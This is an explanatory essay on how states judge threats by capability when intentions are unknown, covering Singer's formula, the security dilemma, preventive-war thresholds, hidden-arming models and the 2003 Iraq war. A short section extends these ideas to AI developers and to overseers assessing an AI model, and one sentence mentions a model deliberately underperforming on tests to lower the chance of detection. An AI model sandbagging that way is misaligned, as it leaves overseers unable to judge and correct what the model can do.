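# Why capability held in reserve is treated as a threat when intentions cannot be verified

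## What capability, intention and threat mean

Threat assessment means judging how much harm another actor might do. In the simplest case, a country's neighbour keeps a large army and does not use it. The country can learn a good deal about that army from its own side of the border. Satellites photograph the tank parks, analysts can estimate the defence budget, and large exercises are hard to hide. But photographs cannot show what the neighbour's government would do with the tanks next spring, or what its successor would do with them in ten years. The government says it is peaceful, but a government planning an invasion would say so too.

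An observer can infer little about a state's intentions from the fact that it has an army, since both peaceful and predatory states keep one. *Disarmament*, an encyclopedia article on arms reduction, lists reasons for keeping armed forces that don't require a plan to attack anyone, including marking a country's independence, keeping order at home and providing jobs. It adds that even countries with no aggressive designs feel serious pressure to build up their arms.

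*Capability* is what an actor could do if it chose to. *Intention* is what the actor would choose to do, now or later. A *capability in reserve* is one that its holder has, or could quickly have, but is not using, such as the neighbour's army. *Latency* is the ability to build a weapon or system soon without having built it. The usual example is a country with a nuclear industry and trained engineers but no bomb. Game theorists call a player's hidden characteristics its *type*, and the characteristic that matters here is mainly whether the player is benign or aggressive.

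A state's intentions can differ from its type. A benign neighbour may intend to attack if it becomes convinced that it is about to be attacked. Tang (2010), in *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict*, makes a related distinction between motives, which are preferences over outcomes, and intentions, which are preferences over ways of getting them. In Tang's view, all states want power, but only malign ones seek it by deliberately threatening others.

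A formal analysis can give different results depending on whether it counts what a party could do or only what it would do. *Epistemic Disturbance in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (Kato, 2026) applies a mathematical model of negotiation to the 1995 talks that merged two competing DVD formats. A working group of computer companies could retaliate throughout the talks, so a stability test that counts every retaliation open to the group gives the same result in every phase. To distinguish the phases, the test must count only the retaliation the group would have wanted to carry out.

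### Singer's formula

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer put the two ingredients of threat into a single line:

Threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

According to Vandepeer's *Rethinking threat* (2011), intelligence agencies were already thinking this way long before Singer wrote it down, and those of the United States, Britain and Australia continued to do so for the next five decades with little criticism. Vandepeer argues that the formula is too simple for terrorist groups, whose membership and boundaries are often unclear. Both terms on the right of the formula are estimates and the result is a perception, so a harmless country can score high.

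Because the formula multiplies capability by intention, perceived threat falls to zero if either does. *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?* (2019), a statistical study of alliances, compares capability without hostile intention to teeth with no wish to bite, and hostile intention without capability to a bite with no teeth. Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* recounts that Singer, writing about disarmament, preferred to remove capability and wanted states to hand their weapons over to the United Nations. Greenhough reads the fall of the Soviet Union at the end of the Cold War as the removal of intent, which brought the threat to zero while the capability remained. That seems to overstate the change, since the warheads still existed and hostile intent could return.

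More often, one factor is unknown and the formula yields only a range. Suppose an observer rates the neighbour's capability at 80 out of 100 but has no idea where its intent lies between 0 and 1. The threat is then somewhere between 0 and 80. If the neighbour's capability were 8, the threat would be between 0 and 8. Capability sets the upper limit on the threat, and an observer who cannot narrow down intent has little else to go on. This is the plainest reason for judging others by what they could do. It also fits the evidence that observers usually have. *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?* reports fairly strong measures of power, proximity and offensive capability, but a struggle to measure offensive intention at all. If capability is the unknown factor, the observer cannot set even an upper limit on the threat.

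Multiplying capability by intent to estimate threat is somewhat questionable. Intent has no natural unit, and the formula treats the two factors as independent when they may not be. For example, a state that acquires the means to take a province may start to want it.

"Unknown" also covers two situations. An observer may have no intelligence about a neighbour's plans, or may have conflicting evidence, such as a defector's account of an invasion plan and an intercepted order to stand the troops down. The observer might put the chance of attack at one half in either case, so that number alone doesn't distinguish them. Kato proposes recording evidence for and against a claim separately, so that an entry can be for only, against only, neither, or both. The observer must still act on a yes or a no, and Kato sets out four consistent rules for converting the entries into one. Under one rule, any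 supporting evidence is enough for a yes, while under another, any contrary evidence is enough for a no. Two governments can therefore read the same conflicting file correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

### The security dilemma

Singer's formula leaves out the observer's own army, which the neighbour is assessing in the same way. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the *security dilemma* in 1950, and the historian Herbert Butterfield described it in a book the following year. *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler, 2008) traces Herz's version to fear itself, because groups that believe they must kill or perish will end up in conflict. Butterfield blamed a failure of imagination. A government knows that it means no harm, but it forgets that the other side "cannot see the inside of your mind" and so cannot share its confidence (quoted in Chisem, 2012, *Can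 the security dilemma explain actual conflicts?*).

The best-known statement of this problem is in Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which argues that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Within a country, people can usually protect themselves without endangering others, for example by putting bars on their windows. But Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any fleet large enough for that could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies.

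One state arms because it is afraid. Its neighbour cannot tell whether the new weapons are for defence, so it arms too. The first state knows that it armed only for defence, so it takes the response as a sign of hostility and buys more weapons. According to Booth and Wheeler, each government must first interpret what the other side is doing and then choose between deterring and reassuring it. Examining the weapons does not help much with the interpretation. For example, the administration of George W. Bush presented missile defence as protection against a few missiles from Iran or North Korea, but critics pointed out that it is also useful to a country that strikes first and expects a weakened response.

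The standard historical example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring anyone nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct, since the German navy was an instrument against Britain but the British navy already threatened German trade and colonies. Chisem, in a student essay, gives Germany a more innocent motive, insurance against a blockade of its coast. If Jervis is right about the fleet's purpose, British suspicion was partly accurate, and the case is a weaker example of tragic misunderstanding than it is usually taken to be. British ministers had to judge at the time what the ships were for, a question writers still dispute more than a century later.

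Some hostile relationships are not security dilemmas. Herz excluded Nazi Germany because it was expansionist, and its neighbours' fear of it did not come from a misunderstanding. Tang regards Stalin's Soviet Union as malign and so excludes the early Cold War, even though relations worsened in the same kind of spiral. This makes the concept hard to apply as events unfold, because a government would need to know whether the other side was malign before it could know whether it was in a security dilemma.

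The dilemma does not affect all states equally. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. They faced much the same uncertainty about intentions, but a mistake would have been far more dangerous for Austria. Britain was protected by the sea, so it could wait until an aggressor had shown itself and still stop it. Austria had strong powers all around and would have been in grave danger by then, so it had to react to smaller signs and interfere more in other countries' affairs.

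### Three uncertainties

Officials who call a neighbour's intentions unclear may be unsure what it wants now, what it will want later, or what it can do. People often confuse these questions, although each depends on different evidence.

Tang names two sources of evidence about what a state currently wants: how it behaves towards other countries and how it responds to a friendly gesture. Neither is conclusive, but both can change an honest observer's judgment.

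A state's future intentions are harder to know than its present ones. Jervis points out that even leaders fully committed to peace cannot bind themselves and their successors to it, since minds change, new leaders arrive and new opportunities appear. Small risks of such a change add up over time. Suppose an observer is certain that a neighbour is peaceful today, but estimates a 2 per cent chance each year that it will turn aggressive and stay so. The chance that it will have turned within twenty years is about one in three, and no proof of present goodwill can lower that figure. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, accepts that nobody can eliminate this uncertainty, for the reason Jervis gives.

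Uncertainty about capability is usually the easiest to reduce, because tanks and factories are physical things that someone can count. An observer cannot learn a state's intentions from the count, but can use it to judge how much those intentions matter and for how long. If a neighbour has scrapped its tanks, a change in its intentions is less dangerous until it can build new ones, and its latency determines how long that takes.

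### Revising a belief about type

Bayes' rule is the standard arithmetic for changing a belief when evidence arrives. For a belief about type it reads:

P(aggressive | evidence) = P(evidence | aggressive) × P(aggressive) ÷ P(evidence)

Here P means probability and the upright bar means "given". In an invented example of the rule, 100 neighbours look alike from outside, but 20 are aggressive and 80 are peaceful. Before any evidence, the chance that any one neighbour is aggressive is 20 per cent.

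Now the neighbour pulls its tanks back from the border. Suppose 64 of the 80 peaceful neighbours would do this, and 8 of the 20 aggressive ones would do it as a ruse. Of the 72 that pull back, 8 are aggressive, so the chance that this one is aggressive drops from 20 to 11 per cent. Suppose also that 76 of the peaceful neighbours and 19 of the aggressive ones would promise peace in a speech. Then 19 of the 95 speakers are aggressive, and a speech alone leaves the chance at 20 per cent. Evidence changes a belief about type only to the extent that one type is more likely than the other to produce it.

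The same arithmetic shows how Butterfield's failure of imagination distorts an observer's estimate. Suppose 18 of the aggressive neighbours would order more tanks, and 48 of the peaceful ones would too, because the observer's own army frightens them. An order for tanks then raises the chance that the neighbour is aggressive from 20 to 27 per cent. An observer who forgets that its army is frightening might assume that only 8 peaceful neighbours would order tanks, and so put the chance at 69 per cent. The whole difference comes from a wrong guess about how peaceful states behave.

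Bayes' rule also bears on an old dispute about worst-case thinking. Booth and Wheeler quote the political scientist Barry Posen's advice that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". Jervis had observed that states do tend to assume the worst when they cannot read motives from weapons. Glaser objects that this inference is flawed, because a state without new information should keep its estimate unchanged, and that assuming the worst can support needlessly provocative policies. The objection is right about belief, since ignorance is no reason to raise an estimate from 20 per cent to 100. A government might still prepare for an attack it thinks unlikely, because what it should do depends on the stakes as well as the odds. The odds at which it would be worth harming or restricting the neighbour first are a separate calculation.

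In practice nobody has a sample of 100 identical neighbours, so the likelihoods are guesses about how peaceful and aggressive actors behave. Observers who guess differently can end up disagreeing more after watching the same events.

### Three relations

The terms "capability" and "intention" were developed to describe states facing other states, but they also fit an AI developer facing the outside world. A company that has built a powerful AI model and shares it only selectively has a capability in reserve, and governments, rivals and the public must judge what the company will do with it. The terms also apply to a third relationship, between an AI model and the people who oversee it. Those people may know from tests that the model can write attack software, but not whether it would do so unprompted. A model's "intention" here means what it would do with a capability if it had the chance,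 and implies nothing about inner experience.

Lessons from one of these relations do not automatically apply to another. An AI model is a file, so its overseers can copy it, test the copies in thousands of staged situations and inspect every number inside it, although they may not understand what the numbers mean. Nobody can rerun 1905 to see how Germany would have acted if the British navy had been different, or inspect a government in the same detail.

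Developers are subject to courts in a way that states are not. A customer or a government can sue a company, and a judge can order it to produce documents or hold it to a contract. Jervis starts from the premise that no institution can make and enforce international law. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states only if they have consented to its jurisdiction. A promise that would be worth little from a state may therefore be worth more from a company, if a court would enforce it.

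The main difference between a developer and its model is how much control others have over each. Overseers can retrain a model or switch it off if they dislike its behaviour. Outsiders cannot retrain a company, but they can change the laws and incentives it faces and hope that its conduct follows. They do have one source of evidence that a model's overseers lack, because people in a company can resign, leak documents or testify about what they saw.

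## Why unknown intentions lead others to judge by capability

The case for judging a neighbour by what it could do has four premises:

1. Outsiders cannot observe a government's intentions.
2. An aggressive government would claim to be peaceful, so its word is worth little.
3. Intentions can change.
4. An observer who trusts the wrong neighbour stands to lose a great deal.

The observer should therefore plan for what the neighbour could do. The best-known defender of this view is the political scientist John Mearsheimer, whose theory is called offensive realism. States have no world government to protect them, so Mearsheimer argues that they must "assume the worst" about one another. Keren Yarhi-Milo quotes the phrase in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), an archival study of how governments assess their adversaries.

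These premises are all plausible, but the conclusion is too vague to act on. Planning for an attack could mean posting a few more soldiers at the border or bombing the neighbour's airfields. The premises also don't establish how likely an attack is. The observer needs some arithmetic to get from them to a decision.

### The threshold for acting first

Suppose the observer can stop an attack in advance, at a cost of C. An attack would cost it L, and p is the probability that the neighbour will attack if nobody stops it. Waiting then costs p × L on average, while acting costs C whether or not the neighbour meant any harm. If the action always works, it is the cheaper choice when

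p > C ÷ L

If acting loses 5 and waiting for a dangerous neighbour loses 100, the threshold is 5 per cent. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) states the same rule as odds in *The Strategy of Conflict*, comparing the loss from wrongly attacking with the loss from wrongly waiting. Acting against a harmless neighbour wastes 5. Waiting for a dangerous one loses 100 when acting would have lost only 5, so the mistake adds a loss of 95. Odds of 5 to 95 are a probability of 5 per cent.

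The threshold falls as the loss grows. It is 0.5 per cent for an attack that would cause a loss of 1,000, and 0.05 per cent for one that would cause a loss of 10,000. Capability therefore comes to dominate the judgement, because a neighbour that could do ten times the damage reaches the threshold at a tenth of the probability, even if its intentions are the same.

Preventive action can also fail, or provoke the retaliation it was supposed to avert. Let s be the chance that it works, r the chance that it provokes retaliation, and R the cost of that retaliation. The condition becomes

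p > (C + r × R) ÷ (s × L)

The table keeps the cost of acting at 5 and the loss from an attack at 100. Retaliation, where it occurs, also costs 100.

| Preventive action | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Always works, no retaliation | 5% |
| Works half the time, no retaliation | 10% |
| Always works, 20% chance of retaliation | 25% |
| Works half the time, 20% chance of retaliation | 50% |
| Works half the time, 50% chance of retaliation | 110% |

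A threshold above 100 per cent means that the observer should not act even if it is sure that an attack is coming.

Waiting also looks better if the observer can change its mind later. If it would see an attack coming nine times out of ten, in time to stop it at the same loss of 5, then trusting a dangerous neighbour leads to an average loss of 14.5 instead of 100. The threshold for acting now rises from 5 to about 34 per cent. Jervis's Britain, protected by the sea, was in roughly this position, but Austria was not. The premise about a very large loss is therefore true of only some of the observers who face the same neighbour.

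The formula also counts only the observer's own losses, and much of the appeal of early action comes from leaving out the harm to peaceful neighbours. A government that acted against every neighbour it rated at 6 per cent would harm 94 peaceful ones for every 6 dangerous ones, yet on the original figures it would still be better off. If it gave a peaceful neighbour's suffering the same weight as its own, and acting did 20 units of harm to such a neighbour, the threshold would be about 21 per cent.

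### Reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The neighbour is making the same calculation, so p depends partly on what the observer does. Schelling illustrates this with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

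Schelling asked whether fears of this kind would build on each other between two players who both reason well. In his first workable model they do not, though it seems obvious that they would. Each side scores 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 if both attack at once and −0.5 for suffering a surprise attack, so peace is the best outcome for both. But each side also has some chance of attacking anyway, through irrationality, by accident or because it really prefers war, and both sides know these chances.

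If the other side's chance is 20 per cent, waiting is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.7, and striking first is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so a sensible player waits. At 60 per cent, waiting is worth 0.1 and striking 0.2, so a sensible player strikes. The two options are worth the same at 50 per cent. If both sides are below that figure, neither has reason to strike, and each can see that the other has none. If one side is above it, the other will strike in self-defence, and the first side, foreseeing this, will strike too. Fear of the other side's fear therefore adds no danger until one side's chance passes 50 per cent, when war becomes certain.

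Fear does compound when it makes an attack somewhat more likely without determining the decision. A nervous burglar is more likely to shoot, which makes the householder more nervous too. Schelling's more important example is a warning system, where the danger can compound even if nobody is nervous. The system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or the reverse, and guarding against one error increases the other. When a government thinks the danger has grown, it sensibly accepts more false alarms, any of which might lead it to attack. This puts its neighbour in more danger, so the neighbour makes the same adjustment.

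How far the danger rises depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose each has a 2 per cent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and that chance rises by half a percentage point for every point of danger it sees in the other. Both settle at 4 per cent. If the chance rises by nine tenths of a point instead, they settle at 20 per cent, and if it rises by a full point, the danger keeps climbing until something else stops it.

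In Schelling's model, both sides would be safer with less sensitive warning systems. But an agreement to reduce sensitivity would be hard for them to verify, because sensitivity depends largely on how long an officer will wait to be sure a warning is real, and no outsider can inspect that.

A serious problem with worst-case planning is that it makes a government more dangerous to its neighbours. If a government will act on even a small chance of attack because the stakes are high, its neighbours have better grounds for acting against it. Two peaceful states could each follow this rule correctly and end up at war.

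### Whether outsiders can know intentions

Sebastian Rosato's 2015 Belfer Center policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, thoroughly defends the premise that intentions are unknowable. Rosato argues that plans for using force are private, and that even in a democracy they are held by a handful of people who want to keep them secret and can lie about them. Observers therefore rely on indirect evidence, either from what kind of state the other is or from how it behaves.

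Rosato thinks the domestic evidence is weak. A state that only wants security might still pursue it by destroying its rivals. A shared ideology doesn't guarantee peace either. Rosato's main example is the First World War, in which Germany fought four other liberal great powers, though it is questionable to call the Kaiser's Germany liberal. Rosato also argues that democracies are no more peaceful than other states. But even if that is true on average, an observer needs to know how dangerous a state is to it in particular, and many political scientists think that democracies rarely fight one another.

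According to the brief, behaviour also reveals little about intentions. Great powers seldom sharply reduce their weapons, because doing so would leave them exposed. They need a mix of weapons for many purposes, so a preference for defensive ones is rarely visible, and delegates at the 1932 World Disarmament Conference could not even agree on which weapons were defensive. Membership in the major security institutions has provided little evidence of states' plans, because joining did not require them to renounce force explicitly. Past conduct is a guide only if the same leader faces the same circumstances.

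In *Correspondence*, Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd and colleagues (2015) disputed Rosato's argument that the intentions of great powers are inscrutable. Glaser had already argued in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that a state's arms build-up can convince an adversary that the state is more dangerous than the adversary had thought. If so, restraint should be able to convince the adversary that the state is less dangerous, and Kydd has modelled when it would.

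Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, sees a problem with this more hopeful view. To prove its good motives, a state must usually make itself more vulnerable to an aggressor. An advantage for defence helps less than one might expect, because it gives every state, aggressive or not, a reason to choose defensive weapons. Only a large concession then tells them apart.

Much of this disagreement is about how much certainty an observer needs. Rosato's arguments show that great powers cannot be *confident* of each other's intentions, but the threshold rule only requires evidence that brings the probability of attack below a certain figure. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, the neighbour's withdrawal of tanks left an 11 per cent chance that it was aggressive. Suppose it makes more gestures, each twice as likely from a peaceful state as from an aggressive one. The chance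 falls to about 6 per cent after the second gesture and 3 per cent after the third. Counting the withdrawal, three gestures are enough if the threshold is 5 per cent, but six are needed if it is 0.5 per cent.

So Glaser and Kydd are more convincing than Rosato when the possible loss is moderate, but Rosato's position gets stronger as the loss grows. The calculation also makes Glaser and Kydd's case look stronger than it is, because it treats the gestures as independent. In practice one government orders all of them, so if the first was a ruse, the others probably are too.

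Rosato's historical evidence is harder to assess. According to the publisher's summary of a 2021 book, Rosato argues that great powers kept mistrusting each other even in cases that scholars usually cite as examples of trust, including Germany and Russia in Bismarck's time, Britain and the United States during their rapprochement, and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War. If so, reassurance rarely removes suspicion, but the suspicion may still have been unreasonable, and better observers might have learned more.

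Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, also points out that leaders in a crisis may not have decided what they will do if their first plan fails, so there may be no definite intention to know. In 1969, during border clashes with China, the Soviet Union raised the alert level of its missile forces in the Far East for several days. A state might do this to prepare for a launch, to frighten its opponent, or to protect its missiles from a first strike, and an observer cannot tell which from the action itself, even one this serious. A later study that Perkovich cites found no evidence that Moscow had seriously considered launching.

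The premise that an aggressive government would claim to be peaceful holds up well, but the Belfer Center brief notes that a peaceful state may also try to look aggressive to deter predators. Voice of America counted 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich judged most of these to be frightening allusions or symbolic gestures, with no change in the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces. At least once, however, in autumn 2022, there was evidence that Russian commanders were preparing for the possible use of nuclear weapons.

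Russia had a huge nuclear arsenal throughout this period, so observers could not tell from its capability which weeks were dangerous. Perkovich also writes that observers who treat every allusion as a threat may give a bully an easy win and stop paying attention before the real danger comes, while those who dismiss every allusion may stumble into a nuclear war.

A state's intentions can change as its capability grows, which strengthens the case for watching capability. *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) responds to an article that interprets Chinese government statements as showing steady intentions. One objection is that even if China's goals are unchanged, its willingness to take risks has risen as its capabilities have grown. A state might want the same island for seventy years and start planning to take it only when it has the ships. An observer who measures capability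 would then also be learning something about future intentions.

### British and North Korean warheads

Capability alone does not determine how threatening a state appears. Wendt (1995), in *Constructing International Politics*, observes that 500 British nuclear warheads are less threatening to the United States than 5 North Korean ones. In Singer's formula, the North Korean warheads score higher only if the estimate of North Korea's hostile intent is more than a hundred times the estimate of Britain's. The real ratio may be smaller, because harm does not rise in exact proportion to the number of warheads, but it is still large.

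Wendt argues that the meaning of weapons depends on the relationship between the states involved. Americans and the British regard each other as friends, and that shared understanding is as much a part of the situation as the missiles. He sees a security dilemma as a shared understanding too, in which states distrust one another so much that they assume the worst. States can make the dilemma worse by arming. They can also weaken it by reassuring others, as Wendt thinks the Soviet Union did in the late 1980s.

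The objection is awkward for Mearsheimer because Wendt accepts all five assumptions of his theory: no authority stands above states, states have some offensive capability, they cannot be completely certain of each other's intentions, they want to survive, and they are rational. Wendt denies that worst-case planning follows from these assumptions. People go to work without being completely certain of getting there safely, because "possibility is not probability".

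A defender of Mearsheimer could fairly answer that friendships end, and that Britain was never a hard case for his theory because it is much weaker than the United States. But the defender would then be relying on an estimate of Britain's intentions instead of assuming the worst.

Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory predicts that states will form alliances against the most threatening state, which need not be the most powerful one. Threat depends on power, distance, offensive capability and perceived intentions, and Walt found that this explained the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan better than power alone did. Three of the four factors concern what a state is able to do and to whom, so threat in this theory still depends mostly on capability. The theory mainly corrects the idea that total strength is the capability that matters, since a few armoured divisions an hour from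 the capital may matter more than a large navy on the other side of the world.

### What leaders and intelligence agencies relied on

These theories cover both how states should judge each other and how they do. Yarhi-Milo tested the descriptive claims using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports from three periods: Britain facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and the United States facing the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. In all three, leaders looked at different evidence from their intelligence services.

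In the late 1970s, American intelligence agencies treated Soviet strategic power as the main guide to Soviet intentions, and those that thought the Soviet Union stronger also thought it more aggressive. Yarhi-Milo attributes this partly to expertise, since the agencies had spent years counting missiles and no one had a reliable way to know what Soviet leaders intended. Some of the reasoning was circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project future Soviet forces, then used those projections to infer intentions.

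Leaders relied more on behaviour and on their own impressions. In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, gave the president a table sorting Soviet conduct into benign, neutral and malignant. The table did not include military capability. The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 dramatically changed Carter's view of Soviet goals, partly because he had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, six months earlier and now felt betrayed. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviet motive for the invasion was mainly defensive. Under Reagan, personal meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped change the president's mind, while the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, discounted Soviet concessions even when they involved sacrifice.

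Neville Chamberlain is the standard warning against trusting impressions. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister was satisfied that Hitler would keep his word, but several Cabinet members doubted it because of Hitler's record of broken promises. The British military chiefs, who judged by capability, also made a serious mistake. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and they thought it unlikely to risk war while it seemed unready. By November the British military attaché in Berlin was correctly predicting war in the autumn of 1939.

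The chiefs' error shows the difference between inferring intentions from capability and planning by capability. In the threshold formula, an enemy's strength belongs mainly in L, the loss if the enemy attacks. The chiefs used it to estimate p, the chance of an attack, and German weakness made them too hopeful. Brzezinski kept the two uses separate in a report to Carter on the Soviet build-up. He wrote that the United States did not know why the Soviets were arming, but "their increased capabilities have consequences for our national security". This is the most defensible form of the capability argument, and it requires no guess about motives.

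Yarhi-Milo concludes that decision-makers do not always assume the worst, which counts against Mearsheimer's theory as a description of how they reason. This finding is weaker evidence about how they ought to reason, because Yarhi-Milo does not assess whether the leaders or the agencies judged correctly. All three cases also involve democracies assessing dictatorships.

### Whether the argument condemns every capable neighbour

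Britain could do terrible harm to Ireland, and France has nuclear missiles that could destroy Berlin. No one in Dublin or Berlin can know what future British and French leaders will intend, and those leaders might form hostile plans and would deny having them. All four premises are true of these neighbours. If those premises justified preventive action, nearly every state would have grounds to attack several others, and those states would have the same grounds to attack it, so the argument must be flawed.

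The best reply is that the premises justify planning, which can be inexpensive. If a measure costs 0.1 and would prevent a loss of 100, it is worth taking once the probability of attack exceeds 0.1 per cent. A government can therefore reasonably keep reserves, spread out its aircraft and watch the border even if it thinks an attack very unlikely, at least when those measures do not frighten the neighbour into arming. Bombing the neighbour has a far higher threshold because it is expensive, may fail and may start the war. On this reading, a government can use capability to judge which neighbours deserve attention, but it needs evidence about what a neighbour is likely to do before deciding to harm it.

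The reply seems right to me, or at any rate hard to avoid, but it gives up a good deal.

The argument began from the claim that nobody can know intentions, but it now depends on an estimate of them. A government that cannot tell whether the chance of attack is 1 per cent or 30 per cent can apply the rule only to measures with so little downside that they are worth taking at either figure.

Some defenders of worst-case reasoning would answer that a large enough loss makes the estimate unnecessary. If a country stands to lose everything, C ÷ L is close to zero and any chance of attack is too much. This overlooks the cost of retaliation. Between two nuclear powers, retaliation could be as bad as the attack itself, so R equals L and the threshold becomes

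p > C ÷ (s × L) + r ÷ s

As L grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but r ÷ s does not change. If a preventive strike has an 80 per cent chance of working and a 20 per cent chance of provoking retaliation, the threshold stays above 25 per cent however large the loss would be.

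## When nobody can be sure what capability exists

The threshold rule assumes the neighbour's capability is known. But if a government is building a nuclear weapon in a tunnel, outsiders may not know the programme exists until the weapon is finished. A rival may also attack a state over a capability that the state does not have.

### A model of hidden arming

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, model this problem as a game between two states that have something to divide, such as territory or influence. One is a target that might arm, and the other is an observer that might attack it first. The game runs as follows:

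1. The target decides in private whether to start arming. Arming is costly, and the weapons arrive only in the next round.
2. The observer looks for evidence. If the target is arming, the observer finds out with some probability. If it is not, there is nothing to find.
3. The observer either attacks or offers a division, which the target can accept or fight over.
4. If there was no war and the target armed, it is now stronger, and the observer must offer it a larger share.

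Each side knows what the other wants. Any target would like to be stronger if it could get away with it, and the observer is unsure only whether this one has started building up its strength. In the earlier example of 100 neighbours, by contrast, aggressive targets were hiding among peaceful ones.

If the observer can always see the target arming, peace holds. When the new weapons would shift the balance of power only a little, the observer prefers conceding a bit more to fighting a war. When they would shift it a lot, the target does not start the programme, because it knows the observer would attack as soon as it did. Debs and Monteiro argue that a threat can deter a weapons programme because starting one is a decision. Economic growth carries on whatever a rival threatens, so a large, rapid shift in power caused by growth may be enough to cause a preventive war, as many theorists had thought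 was true of all such shifts.

If a target can arm undetected, it may be tempted to finish a weapon before the observer can respond. The observer can foresee this, so it may attack without proof. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the target is arming, and its search would find an existing programme 60 per cent of the time. Of 100 such targets, 30 are arming, and the search finds 18 of them and misses 12. It also finds nothing at the other 70, so 82 targets pass the search, and 12 of those, about 15 per cent, are arming. Passing the search halves the observer's estimate of the chance that a target is arming, but if its threshold for attacking is 10 per cent, it will still attack all 82, including the 70 that have no programme.

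The 30 per cent cannot stay fixed, however, because the target also responds to what it expects the observer to do. If it expected an attack whatever the search found, it would gain nothing by arming and so would not arm. The observer would then have no reason to attack, and arming would become attractive again. In equilibrium, the target arms just often enough that a clean search leaves the observer exactly at its threshold for attacking, and the observer attacks some of the time. With a 60 per cent chance of detection and a threshold of 10 per cent, the target arms about 22 per cent of the time.

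When preventive war is more effective, attacks on innocent targets become more likely. An observer that can win quickly and with few losses has a lower threshold for attacking. Targets respond by arming less often, so an attack made without proof is more likely to be a mistake. The table shows this in a simplified version of the game, with the chance of detection fixed at 60 per cent.

| Observer's threshold | How often the target arms | Share of attacks after a clean search that hit an innocent target |
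|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 80% |
| 10% | 22% | 90% |
| 5% | 12% | 95% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 99% |

The observer has to attack often enough that arming is not worth the risk to the target. That rate depends on what the target stands to gain and lose, so the observer does not attack less often to compensate. If it attacks after half of all clean searches, then out of every hundred targets it hits 39 innocent ones when its threshold is 10 per cent, and 44 when its threshold is 5 per cent.

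Better detection can restore peace without being perfect. Suppose the target values a finished weapon at 100, loses 4 by arming and loses another 40 if it is attacked before the weapon is finished. If the observer attacks only when it finds something, arming gains the target 12 on average when the chance of detection is 60 per cent, but loses it 2 when the chance is 70 per cent. In the second case the target does not arm, and the observer can trust a search that finds nothing. This is much of the case for inspection. It also suggests why people who oversee AI models worry about a model that deliberately underperforms on tests, since that lowers the chance of detection.

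### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro apply the model to the American invasion of Iraq. United Nations weapons inspectors were out of Iraq from December 1998 until November 2002, so the United States had a poor chance of detecting a nuclear weapons programme during that time. It also had reason to distrust a search that found nothing, because after the Gulf War of 1991 inspectors had uncovered a much larger nuclear weapons effort than outsiders had known about.

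The threshold was probably also low. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had made American officials more afraid of what an armed Iraq might do, and many of them expected a war to be short and cheap. In October 2002 President George W. Bush argued that the country could not wait for final proof. The journalist Ron Suskind later reported that Vice-President Dick Cheney wanted to treat even a 1 per cent chance of al-Qaeda getting help with a nuclear weapon as a certainty. If the threshold for attacking were 1 per cent, an observer who initially put the chance of a weapons programme at 30 per cent would need a search able to detect nearly 98 per cent of programmes for a clean result to rule out an attack.

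On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and found no significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, which makes Iraq an innocent target in the model's terms.

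The usual explanation for why Saddam Hussein did not do more to clear himself is that he feared Iran, which had fought Iraq from 1980 to 1988. After his capture, Hussein told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how Washington would react to his keeping inspectors out. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann discusses this kind of ambiguity in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), citing a game-theoretic model by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström in which unarmed states have reason to leave rivals unsure whether they are armed. But uncertainty that restrained Iran would also alarm the United States, and Hussein could not easily reassure Washington without revealing Iraq's weakness to Tehran. Debs and Monteiro's basic game leaves out this difficulty because it has only two players.

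Iraq had already been attacked once despite doubt about whether it had a nuclear weapon. Hussein began a crash programme after invading Kuwait in August 1990, hoping to have a first weapon by the following April. Fuhrmann writes that Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, feared Iraq might already have a bomb. The coalition launched its ground war anyway and won within days.

How well the model fits the war is disputed on at least three points, including whether Hussein wanted the ambiguity at all. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020) uses Iraqi records to argue that the regime was trapped by its earlier deceptions, because admitting them might bring more punishment and officials did not reliably carry out orders to cooperate. Washington saw the same ambiguity either way, but a state in that position cannot simply choose to be transparent.

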